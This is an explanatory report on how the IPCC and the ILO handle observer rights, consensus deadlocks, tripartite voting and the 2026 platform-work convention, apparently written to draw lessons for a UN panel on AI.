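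The EU's lack of a vote probably matters very little. All its member states belong to the IPCC, so any of them can sustain an objection that the EU itself cannot.

In March 2019 the Holy See asked for similar treatment, as a "non-member Observer State". The IPCC's *Admission of Observer Organizations* (2020) lists the rights it requested. Most of them match the EU's. Like the EU, the Holy See did not ask to vote or stand for election. But it also asked to co-sponsor states' proposals, have its communications circulated to them, and raise points of order in proceedings that involved it. It wanted its delegation to sit directly after the member countries, ahead of all other observers.

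The policy covers only organisations, so governments would have to admit the Holy See by a separate decision. The Bureau gave a favourable opinion and the secretariat drafted the decision, but governments ran short of time at their February 2020 session and deferred it.

Governments returned to the Holy See's request in September 2022. The United States, Germany and Norway wanted more discussion of whether the rights fitted the IPCC's rules of procedure. Senegal was concerned about unfair competition for funding if an observer could apply as a state. Britain said that some of the requested rights went beyond what the EU had. The secretariat had described the requested rights as similar to the EU's, but Britain was correct about the details, since the EU's list includes neither co-sponsorship nor points of order. In support of the request, the IPCC's legal counsel had confirmed that it was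 in line with the rights the UN General Assembly gave the Holy See in 2004.

Governments had still not decided on the Holy See's application in March 2026, seven years after it applied. The Holy See was not among the 20 observers admitted that month.

| Right | Ordinary observer | European Union | Holy See (requested) | Member government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak in plenary | After all governments | In turn | In turn | In turn |
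| Introduce proposals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attend huddles | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Nominate authors | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Comment on the final draft of a summary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block a decision | No | No | No | Yes |

Observers in the IPCC therefore have very different rights. The EU can propose wording to the governments and defend it, which is close to membership, while a university has to wait to speak until every government has finished. A panel that promised observer status to states or companies without listing their rights would probably have the same arguments over the details that the IPCC has had with the Holy See.

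### The US universities' nominations of 2025

Nomination by observers became much more important in 2025. The US State Department used to nominate American scientists and pay for selected authors to travel to IPCC meetings, but it stopped both that February. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reports that soon after the government decided not to send representatives to a plenary, universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC to recruit American authors. The American Geophysical Union hosts the alliance, whose ten founding members, including Princeton, Yale, Rutgers and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, were all IPCC observers.

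The alliance opened an online portal where researchers could put themselves forward. It had to work quickly because, according to AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access*, the nomination period ran only from early March to mid-April. A university without observer status could not have obtained it in time, because applications require four months' notice. But the IPCC's *Admission of Observer Organizations* (2024) shows that all ten founders were already on the list of observers in January of that year.

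According to AGU, the alliance's members submitted 284 nominations in April 2025, though the alliance later put the number at 282. The IPCC received 3,771 nominations worldwide and selected 664 people, about 18%. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* counts 46 Americans among those selected, more than from any other country.

Those 46 are all the American authors, whoever nominated them, so the alliance's own success rate is uncertain. If it had nominated all of them, its rate would have been about 16%, slightly below the average. The research network Future Earth, another observer, nominated 27 people, of whom five (about 19%) were selected. The samples are small, but these figures show no sign that the Bureau treats observers' candidates much worse than governments'.

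How much difference the alliance made is less clear. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who helped coordinate the nominations, told Inside Climate News that the US total was as high as in the previous assessment, and credited the universities and the American Geophysical Union. Some of the 46 might have been chosen anyway, since other observers and members of the Bureau can also nominate Americans. Still, the government had cancelled its own process, and the alliance gave researchers across the country a way to apply.

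The rule that national organisations must be independent of their governments protected the universities' observer status when the US administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC. The month before, the alliance had nominated another 33 experts for a report on methods of accounting for carbon removal. It has also raised money for authors' travel, since the right to nominate comes with no funding.

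However, the universities could take over only part of the government's role. As observers, they can't comment on the final draft of a summary or object to a sentence during its approval. American scientists were still among the authors, but no observer could speak for the United States when governments went through the text.

### What the non-profit rule means for companies

Companies cannot be IPCC observers, but non-profit associations of companies can. The IPCC lists as observers the International Chamber of Commerce, the International Air Transport Association, the World Coal Association, the International Copper Association and Ipieca, which represents the oil and gas industry on environmental matters. These associations have the same rights as Greenpeace or Yale. They may nominate authors and address the plenary after the governments.

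The rule thus sorts applicants by legal form, which is a poor guide to their interests. It excludes a small manufacturer of solar panels and admits the coal industry's association. The policy requires national organisations to be independent of governments, but it does not require independence from industry or ask applicants to submit a list of funders. A company could also fund a non-profit institute, which could then apply in its own name.

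The rule does have some advantages. An association has to find a position its members can share, so it is less likely than a single firm to promote one product or attack a competitor. The rule also limits the number of commercial observers, which would matter if hundreds of companies wanted to speak.

Companies' employees can take part more directly, as oil company staff did when they helped write the sixth assessment. The observer policy does not prohibit a trade association from nominating an employee of one of its members, though that person would have to pass the IPCC's conflict-of-interest review and would serve as an individual expert. If an AI panel adopted the same rules, a commercial developer could not be an observer itself, but an association of developers could, and the developer's researchers could still help write the report.

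## What happens when the governments in the IPCC cannot agree?

Between January 2024 and October 2026, governments in the IPCC failed at six sessions to agree on when to publish the three working group volumes of the seventh assessment. The dispute then spread to the budget, and the IPCC came within a month of losing the right to spend its money. The governments were not arguing about any finding. No summary was due for approval before 2027, and the authors kept drafting.

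A few governments can hold up the IPCC's work because the plenary decides everything by consensus, "from the titles and outlines of reports to the budget", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting*.

### Six sessions without a timetable

The IPCC's seventh assessment began in July 2023. In January 2024, governments meeting in Istanbul chose 2029 for the Synthesis Report but could not agree on dates for the three volumes it would combine. In Sofia later that year, the secretariat proposed finishing all three between May and August 2028. Climate Home News reported that most countries supported this, including the EU's members, the United States and most of the vulnerable developing countries. The IPCC decides by consensus, so the countries that did not support the proposal were able to block it.

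The next session, in Hangzhou in early 2025, ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). Governments agreed on outlines for the volumes but set no dates. In Lima that October, the working groups' co-chairs offered longer review periods and moved the last two approval sessions back by one and two months. Positions still "remained entrenched", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025).

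In Bangkok in March 2026, governments could not agree on how to prepare for their next discussion of the timetable. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had left it off the agenda because he saw no flexibility. Saudi Arabia, India and others insisted on adding it, although some small delegations had stayed home because it was not listed. Governments then rejected a task group, an options paper and a plan for informal talks, and closed the item without a decision.

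The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) shows that the quarrel had spread to routine business. Governments could not approve the minutes of the previous three sessions because several European countries wanted them to name speakers and Saudi Arabia did not. Saudi Arabia also demanded that a working group remove a workshop report on climate tipping points from its progress report. Skea refused, and the meeting moved on without taking note of the progress report. Near the end of the meeting, Canada complained that governments had heard "basically nothing" about the scientific work.

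Governments took between seven and 23 months to agree on a timetable for each of the first six assessments, according to Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the standoff. By December 2026 they had spent 41 months on the timetable for the seventh.

### The global stocktake and the four options

Most of the disagreement is about the *global stocktake*, a review of collective progress that the parties to the Paris Agreement carry out every five years. Its results are meant to guide countries' next climate targets. Information collection for the second stocktake began in November 2026. A technical assessment runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and the political phase ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028.

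In Addis Ababa in October 2026, Skea opened the session with a paper that set out three possible timetables, and he told governments of another from Antigua and Barbuda. On the second-last day, talks in a contact group produced seven options, which governments eventually reduced to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for Third World Network, a group of NGO observers, gives the dates:

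| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Ready before the 2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 is the co-chairs' proposal from Lima. Option 3 comes from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India, though India objected to the way the chair's paper labelled options by their supporters. Under every option, the physical science volume is ready by May 2028, so governments disagree only about the other two volumes. The dates for the last volume under options 1 and 3 are ten months apart, and the summit falls between them.

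A government that expects pressure to cut its emissions faster has a reason to care about those months. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics, a research group that supports the earlier dates, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors and co-chairs attended the workshops of the first stocktake and challenged countries' arguments. In his account, they established that national pledges fell well short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap. The finding on cost came from the mitigation volume. Under option 3, the next mitigation volume would come out eight months after the summit.

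The effect of a timely report is easy to exaggerate, however. Even under options 1 and 4, two of the volumes would arrive after the technical assessment had ended, in time only for the political phase. Matti Goldberg, formerly of the UN climate convention's secretariat, expects some countries would then say the reports were too long to consider in the time left. He thinks publication in 2028 would put much more pressure on governments but would not change the interests they bring to the talks. Without the volumes, countries could still cite the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the emissions gap, or the IPCC's own special report on cities, due in 2027.

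### Reasons for waiting and reasons for hurrying

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most often for later dates. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) also lists China. Their main argument is that a ministry with a few climate specialists would have to review long drafts from different working groups at the same time, while its delegates also prepared for the UN climate talks. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya in the IPCC, has said that the 2028 schedule leaves researchers in developing countries too little time to finish and publish studies before the cut-off for literature.

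These governments also question whether the stocktake should set the date. Saudi Arabia argued in Bangkok that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying one process. India pointed out that even if governments hurried now, no working group volume of the eighth assessment could be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. The IPCC had already considered the mismatch between its cycle and the stocktakes in 2017, when its options were to shorten the cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update halfway, or keep it at seven and write special reports for each stocktake. The task group that studied these options also ended in deadlock.

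Small island states, the least developed countries as a group, and many developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. Vanuatu said in Lima that a delay would deprive countries of scientific information before key international meetings. In response to the complaint about overlapping reviews, the co-chairs said the overlap was intentional because it lets reviewers compare the drafts. Skea cited the IPCC's rules, which call for sessions to be coordinated "to the extent possible, with other related international meetings".

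The 2028 schedule is tighter than the last two but not unprecedented, so both sides have a point about whether it is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis called it "neither compressed nor rushed", because the seventh assessment includes fewer special reports than the sixth. Climate Analytics (2025) puts the whole cycle at about six and a half years, roughly the same as the fifth and sixth. But by Carbon Brief's dates, the fifth assessment took six years to reach its last working group volume, and the sixth, which the pandemic delayed, took six and a half. By that measure, option 1 would take five years and two months, almost exactly as long as the fourth assessment, and option 3 would take six years.

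The sincerity of the arguments about capacity probably differs by country. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, by an observer at the session, reaches much the same view. Saudi Arabia turned down the longer reviews offered in Lima, and in Bangkok it asked for a rule that would set the length of future cycles without regard to "external factors". This suggests it wants to separate the reports from the stocktake as well as gain time to read them. Kenya has no comparable oil exports to protect, and a shortage of reviewers is a believable reason for its position.

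The deadlock has also been hard on small delegations, which are the least able to stay when a session overruns or to send someone to another meeting. In Bangkok, Nepal warned that many developing countries' delegates would soon have to leave.

### Two different money problems

The IPCC pays for its work from a trust fund. Member governments contribute voluntarily, and the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the UN climate convention also pay in. The European Union is among the three largest contributors, although it is only an observer. The fund covers meetings, publication, translation and, in particular, the costs of experts from developing countries.

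The IPCC spent more than it received in contributions in both 2024 and 2025, and in March 2026 the secretariat projected that its fund would be empty by the end of 2028. The secretariat showed governments nine scenarios, the harshest of which would have suspended many activities and moved all meetings online. South Korea promised to double its contribution that year, and Sweden promised to raise its own by 150%. The Netherlands suggested using the UN's scale of assessments, which takes account of countries' ability to pay, as a guide for contributions. Skea was less worried. He told Carbon Brief, in *IPCC* (2026), that the fund would run into real difficulty during this cycle only if low contributions coincided with high spending.

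The more urgent problem in late 2026 was getting governments to approve spending. Until then, they had approved each year's work separately, which was possible because the competing timetables required the same meetings. From 2027, the timetables set different dates for author meetings and review periods. A budget for 2027 could therefore favour one timetable over another, and some governments objected to budget proposals for that reason. Saudi Arabia had warned in Bangkok that putting off the timetable could leave the IPCC without a budget.

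Governments failed to agree in Addis Ababa. Skea suspended the session on its last evening with neither a timetable nor a budget, and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, explained afterwards that without an approved budget, the secretariat may not use even the money it already has, whether for daily work, authors' meetings or sessions of the panel.

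Governments resumed the session online on 1 December. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to join. Consensus requires only that nobody present sustains an objection, so it gave little protection to governments that could not connect.

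Early on 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and deferred the timetable to a session in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session describes the budget as partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise". Some people following the talks understood that the budget allowed work to continue only until the Singapore session and put off decisions on later milestones, according to a discussion under Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

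Skea said in April that the volumes could be ready for the stocktake only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, the deferral has largely given the countries that wanted later dates what they wanted, even though the plenary never agreed to option 2 or 3.

### The American withdrawal

The US administration kept its delegation away from the IPCC's 2025 meeting in Hangzhou and announced in January 2026 that the country would leave the panel. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin still counted 195 members that March.

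The deadlock began before the United States withdrew, so the withdrawal did not cause it. Governments had failed twice to agree in 2024, when the United States was present and supported the 2028 dates. The trust fund was also already spending more than it received that year. Because the IPCC decides by consensus, American support could not have settled the matter.

The withdrawal threatens the IPCC's income and expertise. About 18% of its authors have come from the United States, more than twice as many as from Britain, the next largest contributor, according to Energy Tracker Asia's *IPCC 62 China key outcomes from the meeting in Huangzhou*. American scientists have mostly stayed so far. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reported in April 2026 that about 50 were still taking part as authors and reviewers. Skea said that other countries had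 made up for lost US contributions during the first Trump administration, and that he saw signs of this happening again.

### Should governments control the schedule?

When governments approve a summary line by line, authors can reject a wording that the chapters do not support. Authors cannot settle a dispute over dates this way, because no study shows whether a volume should appear in July 2028 or April 2029. The co-chairs could say that their schedule was workable but could not adopt it. The dates stay open until everyone agrees, so governments that cannot rewrite a finding can still keep it from being published in time for a particular negotiation, without having to persuade anyone. Skea told Inside Climate News that the uncertainty also makes the work harder for authors, who volunteer hundreds of hours.

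There is still a good case for leaving the schedule to governments. Timing a report for the stocktake is a political choice, even if a sensible one, and scientists who imposed it would invite the accusation Saudi Arabia has already made, that the work plan follows "the political priorities of a select group". Governments also have to review the drafts, and they know better than the co-chairs how many people they have to do it. Their objections led to the longer review periods offered in Lima. The arrangement also worked for more than three decades, with governments agreeing on a timetable within two years in every cycle.

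A majority vote would probably have settled the dates in 2024, but the outvoted governments would still have had to approve the summaries. India says that developing countries' concerns received too little attention during the sixth assessment and that this made the approvals harder. A government that lost a vote on the timetable could retaliate when the text came up for approval, where it would do more damage.

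These arguments justify giving governments a say over when a report appears, but not letting one government stop the secretariat from spending money that others have already contributed. The December deadline did force a compromise on the budget, but it left the timetable as unsettled as before. The UN AI panel has to report every year, so a ten-month delay would use up most of its cycle.

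## How does the ILO give employers and workers a vote?

The International Labour Organization settles most disputes by voting. Governments hold half of the votes in its main assembly, and employers and workers hold the other half. One determined government can stop a decision in the IPCC but can be outvoted in the ILO.

### Four delegates from each state

Under the ILO Constitution, each of the 187 member states sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference, which meets in Geneva every June. Two represent the government, one represents the country's employers and one its workers. They vote individually, so Germany's employer delegate may vote against both the German government and the German trade unions. In practice, employers from all countries meet as one group and workers as another, and each group tries to agree on a position before the vote.

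Delegates may also bring advisers. An adviser may speak only if the delegate requests it and the president of the Conference agrees, and may vote only if the delegate has appointed them as a deputy in writing.

A simple majority decides most questions. To adopt a convention, which is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, the Conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every state sent a full delegation, governments would have 374 votes, employers 187 and workers 187, and a convention would need 499 of the 748. Governments could reach that number only with support from employers or workers. To block a convention, the employers would need another 63 votes, which the delegates of 32 governments could supply.

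Under the Constitution, a vote is also void unless the votes for and against together equal at least half the number of delegates attending. Abstentions don't count toward this quorum, so a group can defeat a popular text by abstaining. In 2005 most employers abstained on a convention about work in fishing, and it failed for lack of a quorum. The Conference adopted a revised version two years later.

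A Governing Body of 56 people runs the ILO between Conferences. Governments hold 28 of the seats, and employers and workers hold 14 each. Ten states "of chief industrial importance", including China, India and the United States, hold permanent government seats. Government delegates elect the other 18 governments every three years, and the employer and worker delegates elect their own members. The Governing Body appoints the Director-General and sets most of the Conference's agenda. Employers and workers therefore help decide which subjects the ILO regulates, as well as what the rules will be.

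### Who counts as representative

Each government nominates all four of its country's delegates, including the employer and worker delegates, who are supposed to be independent of it. The ILO Constitution requires the government to choose those two in agreement with the country's "most representative" organisations of employers and workers, if such organisations exist.

The meaning of "most representative" soon led to a dispute. In 1921 the Dutch government chose its workers' delegate in agreement with three trade union federations, over the objections of a fourth, which was the largest. The Permanent Court of International Justice upheld the choice in 1922, in its first advisory opinion. It reasoned that the delegate should represent the country's workers as a whole, and the three federations together had more members than the largest. Under this test, an organisation's size counts, but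 the largest has no automatic right to the seat.

Objections to a nomination go to the Credentials Committee, which has one member from each of the three groups. After the committee investigates and reports, the Conference may refuse to admit the delegate by two-thirds of the votes cast. This threshold protects delegates from a hostile majority, but it also makes it harder to exclude delegates whom governments picked for being compliant.

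As Belarus shows, the test can do little where unions are not free. A government can fairly easily reach agreement with the most representative union if it has jailed the leaders of the others. In June 2026, the Credentials Committee faced questions about the legitimacy of the official Belarusian delegation while dozens of the country's union leaders were in prison, according to *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) by IndustriALL, a global federation that campaigns for industrial unions.

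The Constitution also guards against lopsided delegations. If a state names only one of its two non-government delegates, or the Conference refuses to admit one of them, the other may sit and speak at the Conference but not vote. This stops a government from gaining a vote by sending a friendly employer and leaving the workers' seat empty. But when a government breaks its obligation to name an employer, the rule unfairly penalizes the workers' delegate, who loses the right to vote while the government's own two delegates keep theirs.

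### Negotiating the platform-work convention

The ILO applied these rules to a subject that is partly AI when its Conference adopted Convention No. 193, its newest treaty, on 12 June 2026. The convention covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers, couriers, domestic workers and people who label data for AI companies. Software often sets their pay, assigns their tasks and closes their accounts.

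The Governing Body put platform work on the agenda in 2023, and the Conference negotiated the text in 2025 and 2026. The ILO normally discusses a convention at two annual sessions. Joyce (2026), in *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026*, traces this practice to a 1925 proposal by Alfred O'Rahilly, an Irish government representative, who wanted the first session to settle the principles and the second the details. Chambers, a member of the British employers' delegation, writes in *Shaping the future of work* that the first round on platform work was mostly about definitions.

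A committee of governments, employers and workers did the drafting. The ILO weights votes in such committees so that each of the three groups has the same total, which gives governments a third of the voting power instead of the half they have in the full Conference. The employers and the workers each speak through one representative. In *Global Platform Worker Power at the International Labour Conference*, Anousha P. describes negotiations that ran until midnight, and until six in the morning on the last day, with hundreds of amendments to get through. Anousha P. supported platform workers at the talks and accuses the employers of stalling. The British employers' account doesn't mention stalling, but it describes delegates lobbying their own governments about wording they disliked.

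As time ran out, the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated several articles behind closed doors, with the committee's chair present. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) lists these articles, which include those on the responsible use of automated systems, on explanations and reviews of automated decisions, and on closing workers' accounts. The convention's rules on AI are therefore largely the result of private negotiation between the two groups.

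In *ILC114* (2026), a closing statement on behalf of its member states and Norway, the European Union complained that governments had received the agreement "as a fait accompli" although they would have to ratify and apply it. The EU called this "unacceptable" but still supported the convention. Its options were limited because employers and workers together have two-thirds of the weighted votes in committee, and a government that reopened one article could have undone the whole agreement.

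De Stefano points out that this has a practical drawback, because courts and officials interpreting a treaty often look at what its negotiators said, and there is less of a record for these articles. De Stefano, who assisted the Workers' Group and wrote a draft convention for the international trade union confederation, knows the talks well but was not neutral.

### The vote of 12 June 2026

Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, as does De Stefano. The lawyers MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, report 38 abstentions.

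Delegates cast 414 votes for or against the convention. It needed 276 votes in favour and received 406, or about 98%. Even if abstentions had counted as votes, it would have needed 300. The vote also met the quorum, because 414 is more than half of the 748 delegates who could have attended.

The eight opponents were delegates, although MacDonald and colleagues describe them as countries. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against, and if each used both of its votes, they account for four of the eight. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* quotes the American representative, Lorenzo Riboni, who argued that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and harm the workers they are meant to help. Britain, India, Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile and Libya abstained. China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa voted in favour.

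The totals don't show how the employers voted, since governments and workers could have cast all 406 votes in favour. But the employers' group can have up to 187 delegates, and at most a few dozen delegates across all groups opposed the convention or abstained, so employers clearly did not vote against it in large numbers.

### What employers and workers won

Workers won a binding treaty that covers the self-employed as well as employees. Many platforms treat their workers as independent contractors, who fall outside much of labour law, so a treaty for employees alone would have left many platform workers out. The table lists the treaty's main duties and their limits.

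| Subject | What states must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Apply the convention to all platforms and platform workers, in the formal and informal economy | A state may exclude limited categories if there are substantial special problems, after consulting both sides |
| Employment status | Ensure correct classification, guided mainly by the facts of the work | National law still defines who is an employee |
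| Pay | Ensure full and timely payment, and any applicable minimum wage for employees | States need only consider a minimum wage for the self-employed |
| Automated systems | Make platforms tell workers, before they start, which systems monitor them or generate decisions about their work | No duty to disclose how a system works in detail |
| Automated decisions | Give workers a written explanation of significant harmful decisions, and a review if a platform withholds pay or closes an account | Only on request, with the review "as appropriate" and employment status taken into account |
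| Closing accounts | Prohibit discriminatory or otherwise unlawful suspensions and terminations | National law largely decides what is unlawful |

Most of the limits match what employers had asked for. Ewa Staworzynska, who spoke for American employers after the first round, wanted the text to respect the different kinds of employment status in national law and not to give employees and the self-employed identical rights (The Jakarta Post, *Apindo global framework for platform workers must be adaptive support MSMEs*, 2025). In their account, British employers single out a minimum wage for self-employed people as something business could not have accepted, and the convention does not require one.

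The articles on automated management survived employers' opposition in a softened form. MacDonald and colleagues, whose firm represents employers, say the articles were heavily contested, partly on the argument that the ILO may regulate labour but not technology. De Stefano considers them the first express rights concerning automated systems at work in any binding international labour treaty.

How much these provisions protect workers depends on how some vague phrases are interpreted. The convention requires "responsible use" of automated systems but says only that this must be consistent with fundamental labour rights. It also requires "appropriate human involvement" when a platform explains or reviews a decision. De Stefano reads this as a right to have a person examine the case and reverse the decision if necessary, but a platform could argue that having a clerk confirm the software's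 output is enough. National courts and legislators will have to decide what the phrases mean, and the ILO's Committee of Experts will comment on their decisions. Vague wording lets both sides in a negotiation sign, but a scientific assessment that used a term like "responsible use" without defining it would tell readers very little.

Neither side got everything it wanted, even where their aims overlapped. In *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026), the World Employment Confederation, which represents private employment agencies, regrets that the convention does not prohibit charging fees to job seekers. Platform workers had also argued for a ban on fees. The confederation's president, Bettina Schaller, nevertheless said the industry could be "reasonably satisfied".

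The Conference had planned to accompany the convention with a Recommendation containing detailed, non-binding guidance, but it ran out of time. This probably hurt workers more than employers, since governments now have less to go on when they interpret the convention's vague phrases. Human Rights Watch and the EU both want the ILO to finish the Recommendation.

### The 2026 meeting on AI in manufacturing

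The ILO also uses the three-group format for smaller meetings that produce guidance instead of treaties. In November 2025, the Governing Body decided to hold one on AI in manufacturing, and it took place in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2026. The ILO invited governments to nominate representatives and told them the aim was to adopt conclusions, with recommendations for future action.

IndustriALL had proposed the meeting. According to its *ILO adopts conclusions on artificial intelligence in the manufacturing industry*, the workers' group included trade unionists from Argentina, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Singapore, Sweden and the United States, with a European trade union federation as adviser. The employers sent a small delegation. It included Markos Kallis of a Cypriot employers' federation, according to KiprInform's *Oev joins ILO technical committee on artificial intelligence in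 manufacturing*.

The three groups discussed the effects of AI on productivity, employment, skills and working conditions, and adopted joint conclusions on promoting decent work and productivity. Digital Watch's *ILO sets first global framework for AI use in manufacturing sector* calls them a framework for an industry that employs nearly 500 million people, but that word overstates their force because they are not binding. Their practical effect depends partly on what the Governing Body asks the ILO's staff to do with them, and it is unclear whether the Governing Body approved them in November 2026.

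AI developers have no seats of their own at such meetings. They can take part through an employers' organisation, where they are a small minority among firms that mostly buy AI or don't use it. Manufacturers in the same group may want cheap, reliable systems and may disagree with developers about who should pay when a system fails. The employers' vote may therefore not reflect the views of the companies that know most about AI.

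More meetings of this kind are likely, because in June 2026 the Conference committed the ILO to convening experts on AI and social dialogue, the ILO's term for negotiation and consultation among the three groups. The groups disagree about where AI belongs on the agenda. In that month's talks on gender equality, employers argued that only the platform-work committee should deal with gender bias in AI. The workers' group kept the issue in the conclusions, according to IndustriALL.

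### What observers may do

Organisations outside the three groups can attend the Conference, but they have much weaker rights than delegates. The ILO's table of these rights from 2019, which a guide on Issuu reproduces, separates the right to speak from the rights to move amendments and to vote. In outline, they are as follows:

| Participant | Speak in plenary | Move amendments | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
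| Delegate | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the state has lost its vote or the delegation is incomplete |
| Adviser | If the delegate asks and the president agrees | Only as a deputy | Only as a deputy |
| Intergovernmental organisation | With the president's permission | No | No |
| Observer state | With the president's permission | No | No |
| International non-governmental organisation | If the president and vice-presidents agree | No | No |

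The Conference elects one vice-president from each of the three groups. Through them, employers and workers have a say in which campaigners address the plenary. In the IPCC, observers need only wait until the governments have finished speaking. Non-governmental organisations with a standing consultative relationship have regular access to ILO meetings, while others need an invitation for a particular item.

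Observers use these rights mostly to make statements and talk to delegates. CICOPA's secretary general, who spoke for the cooperative movement in June 2025, called for a binding convention on platform work (CICOPA, *Is this a giant leap in the making*). EPLO, an intergovernmental organisation for public law, followed the 2026 negotiations and attended the adoption (EPLO, 2026).

The EU has no vote of its own in the ILO either, but its 27 member states have 54 government votes and can propose the amendments the EU wants.

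Decisions about who may observe can be as political in the ILO as in the IPCC, but the ILO can settle them by a vote. In June 2026 the United States, Israel and Argentina forced a vote on Palestine's status as a non-member observer state. Joyce, who attended for the Irish trade unions, reports that a large majority confirmed it. The IPCC needs consensus, so the Holy See has waited seven years for it to decide on a comparable request.

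### Who is missing from the three groups

The main criticism of tripartism is that the workers' delegates do not represent most workers. More than half of the world's workers are in the informal economy, without a formal contract or effective legal protection, and few of them belong to a trade union. The test of representativeness compares organisations with one another but does not measure what share of the workforce each represents, so a union federation can hold a country's only workers' seat even if most workers there have never had the chance to join it.

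Platform workers had this problem during the talks on their own convention. Dozens of them came to Geneva in 2026, but only the workers' spokesperson could negotiate. Anousha P. explains that the platform workers relied on WIEGO, a network for women in informal employment whose members knew the ILO's procedures. To answer the ILO's questionnaires before the talks, an organisation had to know when and where to reply and how to read legal drafting. A coalition helped 22 grassroots groups submit a joint response in 2025.

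Critics also find gaps in the convention. *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion* (Hiriyur, 2026) argues that it overlooks the combined disadvantages that platform workers from marginalised groups face. Shaira Tovar of the Mexican platform workers' union UNTA likewise wanted specific protection for women. The negotiators did give migrants and refugees their own article, so they were willing to single out some groups but not others.

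It is hard to prove that better representation would have changed this. IT for Change's *Joint statement 'No Worker Left Behind'* recounts that more than 30 workers' and civil society organisations asked for a stronger text before the Conference. The workers' group supported much of what such organisations wanted but still had to bargain with the employers. A workers' group with more couriers and domestic workers would have faced the same employers and deadline.

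People within the system reply that unions already bring informal workers in. Platform workers described their experience at meetings of the workers' group, and the group's negotiators used what they heard. Lucy Mugo, who helped found an association of data labellers in Kenya, explained the hidden costs and fees of her work, which strengthened the group's case against such charges. Tannaree Jaruprasit, a delivery worker who leads a riders' association in Thailand, addressed the opening session of the negotiations. The International Domestic Workers Federation's *114th International Labour Conference* (2026) says that domestic workers took part through committees, meetings with delegates and the plenary. The federation also credits the ILO's 2011 convention on domestic work to decades of organising by domestic workers themselves.

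Unions and employers' organisations also have a principled claim to keep the votes. Their members can elect and remove their leaders, and in many countries the organisations can commit their members to an agreement. A campaigning organisation may know more about informal work, but a government would struggle to check whom it represents. If the ILO gave such organisations votes, it would need a new test of how representative they are, and governments could fill the new seats with friendly groups.

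The reply is more convincing about information than about power. Mugo could give the negotiators an argument, but she could not stop them from trading it away in the closed talks. Access also depends on the goodwill of unions that may compete with newer associations for members. The convention's text partly supports this criticism. The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) requires a state that wants to exclude some workers or platforms to consult the representative organisations of employers and workers and, "where they exist", organisations representing platforms and platform workers. The negotiators would not have needed to add the second group if the established organisations already spoke for everyone.

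## What happens when an ILO voting group rejects the experts' findings?

Employers, workers and governments negotiate the text of an ILO convention, but independent jurists are the first to judge whether a country applies it. From 1989 the employers' group disputed the jurists' finding that an ILO convention protects the right to strike. The jurists kept to their finding, but in 2012 the employers halted the procedure in which delegates use such findings to press governments. The dispute eventually went to the International Court of Justice.

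### The jurists and the delegates

The ILO's Committee of Experts, set up in 1926, has 20 jurists, whom the Governing Body appoints in a personal capacity. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the advisory opinion that came out of the dispute, describes how the committee works. Governments send it periodic reports on how they apply ILO conventions, and trade unions and employers' associations can add information. The committee issues an *observation* if it finds a serious problem and a *direct request* if it wants technical details. Its annual report includes a General Survey, which compares law and practice across member states.

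The report then goes to the Committee on the Application of Standards, which consists of government, employer and worker delegates and meets during the annual Conference. This committee picks a list of country cases from the experts' observations, discusses them and reports to the full Conference for approval. *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) describes the Committee of Experts as the exception in a supervisory system that otherwise draws on the three groups.

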